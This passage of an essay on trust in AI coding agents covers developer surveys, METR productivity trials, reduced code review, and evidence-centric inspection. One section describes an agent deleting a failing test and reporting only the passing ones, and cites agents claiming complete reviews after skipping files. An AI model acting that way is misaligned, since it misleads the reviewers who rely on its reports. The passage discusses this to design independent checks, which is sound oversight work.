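| "I trust it when I can easily verify the output" | 48.0 |
| "I trust it for many tasks, but not important work decisions" | 16.3 |
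| "I trust it for low-risk work tasks only" | 16.3 |
| "I do not trust it for most work tasks" | 12.3 |
| "I trust it for many tasks, including important work decisions" | 6.6 |
| "Not sure / I do not use AI tools" | 0.5 |

The 6.6 per cent figure probably underestimates how many would use AI for an important decision. Respondents could choose only one answer, and those who said they trust output they can easily verify might also use it for an important decision that they can easily verify.

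Stack Overflow adds up the four answers that express some trust and gets 87 per cent, which it calls a huge increase from 31 per cent in 2025. But it asked the question differently in 2025, and the new total includes people who trust AI only for low-risk tasks, as well as the 48 per cent who want to verify the output. Checking the output is sensible, but it isn't quite trust in Mayer and colleagues' sense, which doesn't depend on monitoring. Our World in Data adds that the respondents are not a random sample, because frequent users of the site are more likely to see the survey.

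Developers' habits suggest that they trust AI more for some tasks than for others. In Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), 67 per cent of those who develop with AI use it to generate code in familiar areas, and only 20 per cent use it to deploy, operate or troubleshoot live systems. Some of the difference may come from employers who don't give agents access to live systems, whatever their developers think.

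A survey by Sonar, published in January 2026, suggests that many developers don't act on their doubts about AI-generated code. Sonar sells code-review tools, so it benefits when companies worry about unchecked code. ITPro's *So much for ‘trust but verify’* reports that 96 per cent of respondents did not fully trust AI-generated code to work correctly, yet fewer than half said they reviewed it before committing it. According to the article's headline, nearly half don't check. Both could be true if the remaining developers check only some of the code.

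Sonar found that 96 per cent of developers don't fully trust AI-generated code, yet fewer than half always check it before committing. This is less alarming than it looks, because a developer who expects an agent to be right 99 times in 100 doesn't fully trust it either, and she may reasonably skip the check for a help page. She may also commit the code first and review it in the pull request. Sonar's more useful finding is that 38 per cent find AI-generated code harder to review than a colleague's, so they may have the least time to check the code that most needs it.

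### How well developers judge their own speed

Using an agent every day doesn't necessarily correct a mistaken view of it. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) report a randomised trial at METR in which 16 experienced developers worked on 246 tasks in projects they knew well, with AI randomly allowed or forbidden on each task. The developers predicted beforehand that AI would cut their time by 24 per cent. Afterwards they believed it had cut their time by 20 per cent, when it had actually increased their time by 19 per cent.

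The slowdown result is now dated, since the developers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. METR (2026) began a second experiment with newer tools in August 2025. In that experiment, ten developers from the first trial took 18 per cent less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more. For 47 new recruits, the estimate was 4 per cent less time, with an interval from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more.

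METR considers these figures unreliable, and probably too low. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30 and 50 per cent of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. Others couldn't say how long a task had taken, because they worked on something else while the agent ran.

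METR's update doesn't compare the new times with what the developers believed, so it is unknown whether they have become better judges of their own speed. A developer could also misjudge her speed while judging the correctness of patches well. But the first trial shows that developers can share a strong impression of a tool after months of practice and still be wrong about the direction of its effect. In presenting a later survey on the value of AI tools, METR (2026) warned that respondents find complex quantitative questions hard to answer accurately. A team that wants to know how often its agent is right should count its correct results rather than rely on developers' impressions.

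### Less review per change

Counting takes reviewers' time, which agents have made scarcer. A study by He and colleagues examined a software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that each engineer should merge twice as many pull requests within a year. The 802 developers in the study approached that target in the tenth month. By then the company had 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer's load had doubled.

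| Share of pull requests with | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89 | 68 |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39 | 21 |
| Approval without comment | about 50 | about 50 |
| An automated AI review | 19 | 84 |

People reviewed more changes in total, since 68 per cent of the larger number is well over twice the old count. But the number of changes no human reviewed rose about ninefold on these figures. The median reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month and approved roughly twice as many without comment. An approval without comment doesn't prove that the reviewer hadn't read the code, because good code may not need any.

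It is hard to say whether this was overtrust. Rates of reverts and later fixes stayed flat, which suggests that the company could safely review less. He and colleagues warn that these rates miss some defects, outages and harm to maintainability, so flat rates rule out only a sudden drop in quality. With author, month and size accounted for, AI-written changes were no less likely than others to get a human review, although they took about 20 per cent longer to merge once review began.

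Evidence from public projects is mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined 224 organisations and found that people reviewed AI-written pull requests less often, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor, so a few very active contributors may account for it. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which AI-generated code went through 11.8 per cent more rounds of review. He et al. found no such difference at their company.

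Trust did not appear well calibrated in the open-source projects that *On Autopilot?* (2026) examined. Most pull requests that a person wrote with AI closed without explicit review. Those from contributors with little ownership of the code went through faster, and with less scrutiny, than those from core members. The reverse was true of human-only changes. Contributors with little ownership may have been submitting easier changes, but someone who doesn't know the code is also less likely to notice an agent's mistakes.

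### Inspecting evidence instead of every line

Aleti and colleagues propose that developers examine selected evidence for a change instead of trying to read everything. In this approach, which they call evidence-centric inspection, a reviewer asks whether she has enough justification to rely on the change. She examines the output, the process that produced it, and the agent's account of its own uncertainty.

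Suppose an agent changes how the shop refunds customers who paid partly with a voucher. The pull request has 900 lines in 20 files.

| Part | Question for the reviewer | Evidence she could use |
|---|---|---|
| Output | Does the customer get the right amount? | Results for refund cases that the accounts department wrote |
| Process | Did the agent plan sensibly and use its tools properly? | The files it read and the commands it ran |
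| Stated uncertainty | Does it describe its limits accurately? | Its assumptions and untested cases, with its past record of such warnings |

She might find that all the refund cases pass, that the agent read the voucher rules before editing, and that it stated an assumption that the shop never refunds a voucher in cash. She would then ask the accounts department whether that is true and read the 60 lines that calculate the amount. The other 840 lines would get little or no human attention, which saves her time but could let errors in them go unnoticed.

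Aleti and colleagues want tools that condense an agent's activity into its main decisions, assumptions and risks, and link each piece of code to the requirement behind it. They also want reviewers to check that the agent still serves the team's purpose when requirements change.

Lee and See's work gives a reason to combine several kinds of evidence. They argue that people base trust in a machine on its performance (what it does), its process (how it works) and its purpose (why its designers built it). Trust based on only one of these tends to be fragile. A reviewer who has only seen the agent's code pass tests may lose all confidence after it issues one wrong refund. If she also knows that the agent hadn't read the voucher rules before writing that code, she can limit her doubts to changes it makes without reading the relevant rules.

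### Fifty reviews for a hundred patches

The benefit of selective review depends on how well the selection works. Suppose an agent writes 100 patches, 40 of them faulty. Reviewers have time to check 50 and catch 80 per cent of the faulty patches they check.

Suppose an agent writes 100 patches, 40 of them faulty, and reviewers check 50, catching 80% of the faulty ones they check. If they choose the 50 at random, they will check 20 faulty patches on average and catch 16 (0.8 × 20). If the agent instead marks 50 patches as doubtful, and these include 35 of the faulty ones, reviewers who check the marked patches will catch 28 (0.8 × 35). For the same amount of work, they let 12 faulty patches through instead of 24.

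| The 50 patches that reviewers check | Faulty ones among them | Caught | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 20 | 16 | 24 |
| Marked as doubtful, with informative marks | 35 | 28 | 12 |
| Marked as doubtful, with marks that carry no information | 20 | 16 | 24 |
| Marked as doubtful, with marks that point the wrong way | 5 | 4 | 36 |

The agent's marks help reviewers only to the extent that they indicate which patches are faulty. If the agent marks patches without regard to their faults, reviewers do no better than chance, though they may feel more confident. If it tends to mark good patches, reviewers would do better to ignore the marks.

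Reading faster is no substitute for good marks. If the reviewers spent the same hours skimming all 100 patches and their catch rate fell to 40 per cent, they would catch 16, the same as with random choice. Checking all 100 properly would catch 32, so good marks provide most of that benefit for half the work.

The example treats all faults as equally harmful. One of the five faulty patches that the agent didn't mark might charge customers twice, so the shop should still review every payment patch, whether or not the agent marks it.

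The team also has to find out whether the marks are informative, which it can't do by checking only marked patches. If it spent 40 reviews on marked patches and 10 on a random sample of the others, it would catch about 23 faulty patches instead of 28, but it could estimate how many unmarked patches are faulty. That share would be about 1 in 10 if the marks are good and 4 in 10 if they are useless, and a few rounds of sampling would probably reveal the difference.

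### What developers have tried

Developers already use AI to direct their attention during code review. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79 per cent used it to understand pull requests or guide their review. Far fewer used it to decide where to look, with 25 per cent using it to prioritise the changes in front of them and 13 per cent to choose between pull requests. These figures don't show whether AI helps developers find more faults. The study also found no evidence that AI review removes the difficulty of reviewing so much AI-written code.

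Evidence-centric inspection as a whole is still a proposal, and the calculation with 100 patches shows only how much the marks would help if they were informative. Showing reviewers selected evidence could also raise their confidence more than their accuracy, as one interface for finding agents' errors did. Baltes and colleagues report that people sometimes trust a system just because it seems to offer an explanation.

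Researchers could test the agent's marks by giving three groups of developers the same patches and the same amount of time. One group would see the agent's real marks, another would see random marks that looked the same, and the third would see none. If the group with random marks caught no more faults than the group without marks but felt more certain, the marks would be causing overtrust.

Training has been partly tested as a way to calibrate trust. In a study by Shah and colleagues, students using GitHub Copilot trusted it more after seeing correct output and less after seeing wrong suggestions. Both changes were in the right direction, but the study can't show that the students' trust ended up better calibrated. Shah and colleagues recommend giving students hard tasks in large programs so that they see where the tool fails. They also want courses to teach code reading, debugging and testing.

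### An agent that chooses its own evidence

Aleti and colleagues write that the trustworthiness of the system under review becomes partly a property "of what it chooses to reveal". But if the agent selects the evidence, it can make itself look trustworthy, and evidence-centric inspection would then produce the overtrust it should prevent.

An agent can mislead a reviewer without stating anything false. Suppose it correctly reports that 12 refund tests pass but leaves out that it deleted a thirteenth test that failed. The reviewer checks the 12 results, finds them accurate and approves the change. The agent need not intend to deceive, since training could reward such reports. The danger is realistic, since agents in recent tests often claimed a complete review after skipping files.

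Developers can best guard against misleading evidence from an agent by using tests and records that it doesn't control. If the agent is writing refund code, for example, the accounts department can write the test cases before it starts. A separate system can run those tests and publish the results, along with a list of any missing tests. The harness that runs the agent can keep a log that the agent can't edit. The team can also decide in advance what every pull request must contain, so that the agent can't leave out information that looks bad.

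With these arrangements, the agent can still recommend where to look, but the reviewer doesn't depend on its recommendation alone. This greatly weakens the objection for the agent's output and process, but less so for its assumptions and doubts, because no outside system can list everything the agent took for granted. For those, the team has to rely on the agent's record of useful warnings.

Independent evidence has limits too. The accounts department may forget the same awkward case that the agent overlooked. A complete log is too long to read, and if a second model summarises it, that model may miss the same problems as the first. Writing independent tests also takes people's time, which is already scarce. For refunds, that time is easy to justify because the shop can reuse the tests on every later change. For a one-off script, reading the code may be quicker.

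### Review after release

Aleti and colleagues also propose continuing the review after the code is released. The team would treat the code as provisional while AI agents monitor its execution records, use of computing resources, security warnings and departures from what the team expected. They have not tested this proposal on a development team either.

The shop could send 5 per cent of refunds through the new code and compare each amount with the original payment. If the two didn't match, the system would switch back to the old code and alert a developer. A fault that the tests missed might then affect a few customers instead of thousands.

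Rare faults would still take a while to appear. Suppose the shop makes 2,000 refunds a day and the new code gets 1 in 1,000 wrong. If the new code handles 5 per cent of refunds, or 100 a day, the first error would appear after about ten days on average. If the shop moved all refunds to the new code after a quiet week, it would probably do so before seeing the fault.

Monitoring also works only for harm that someone can detect and undo. The shop can correct a wrong refund, but it can't recall leaked card numbers, so code that handles them needs review before release. And if the agent that wrote the refund code also decides whether the refunds look normal, it is again choosing the evidence used to judge its own work. The shop should instead compare refunds with the original payments in the payment provider's records, which the agent can't change.
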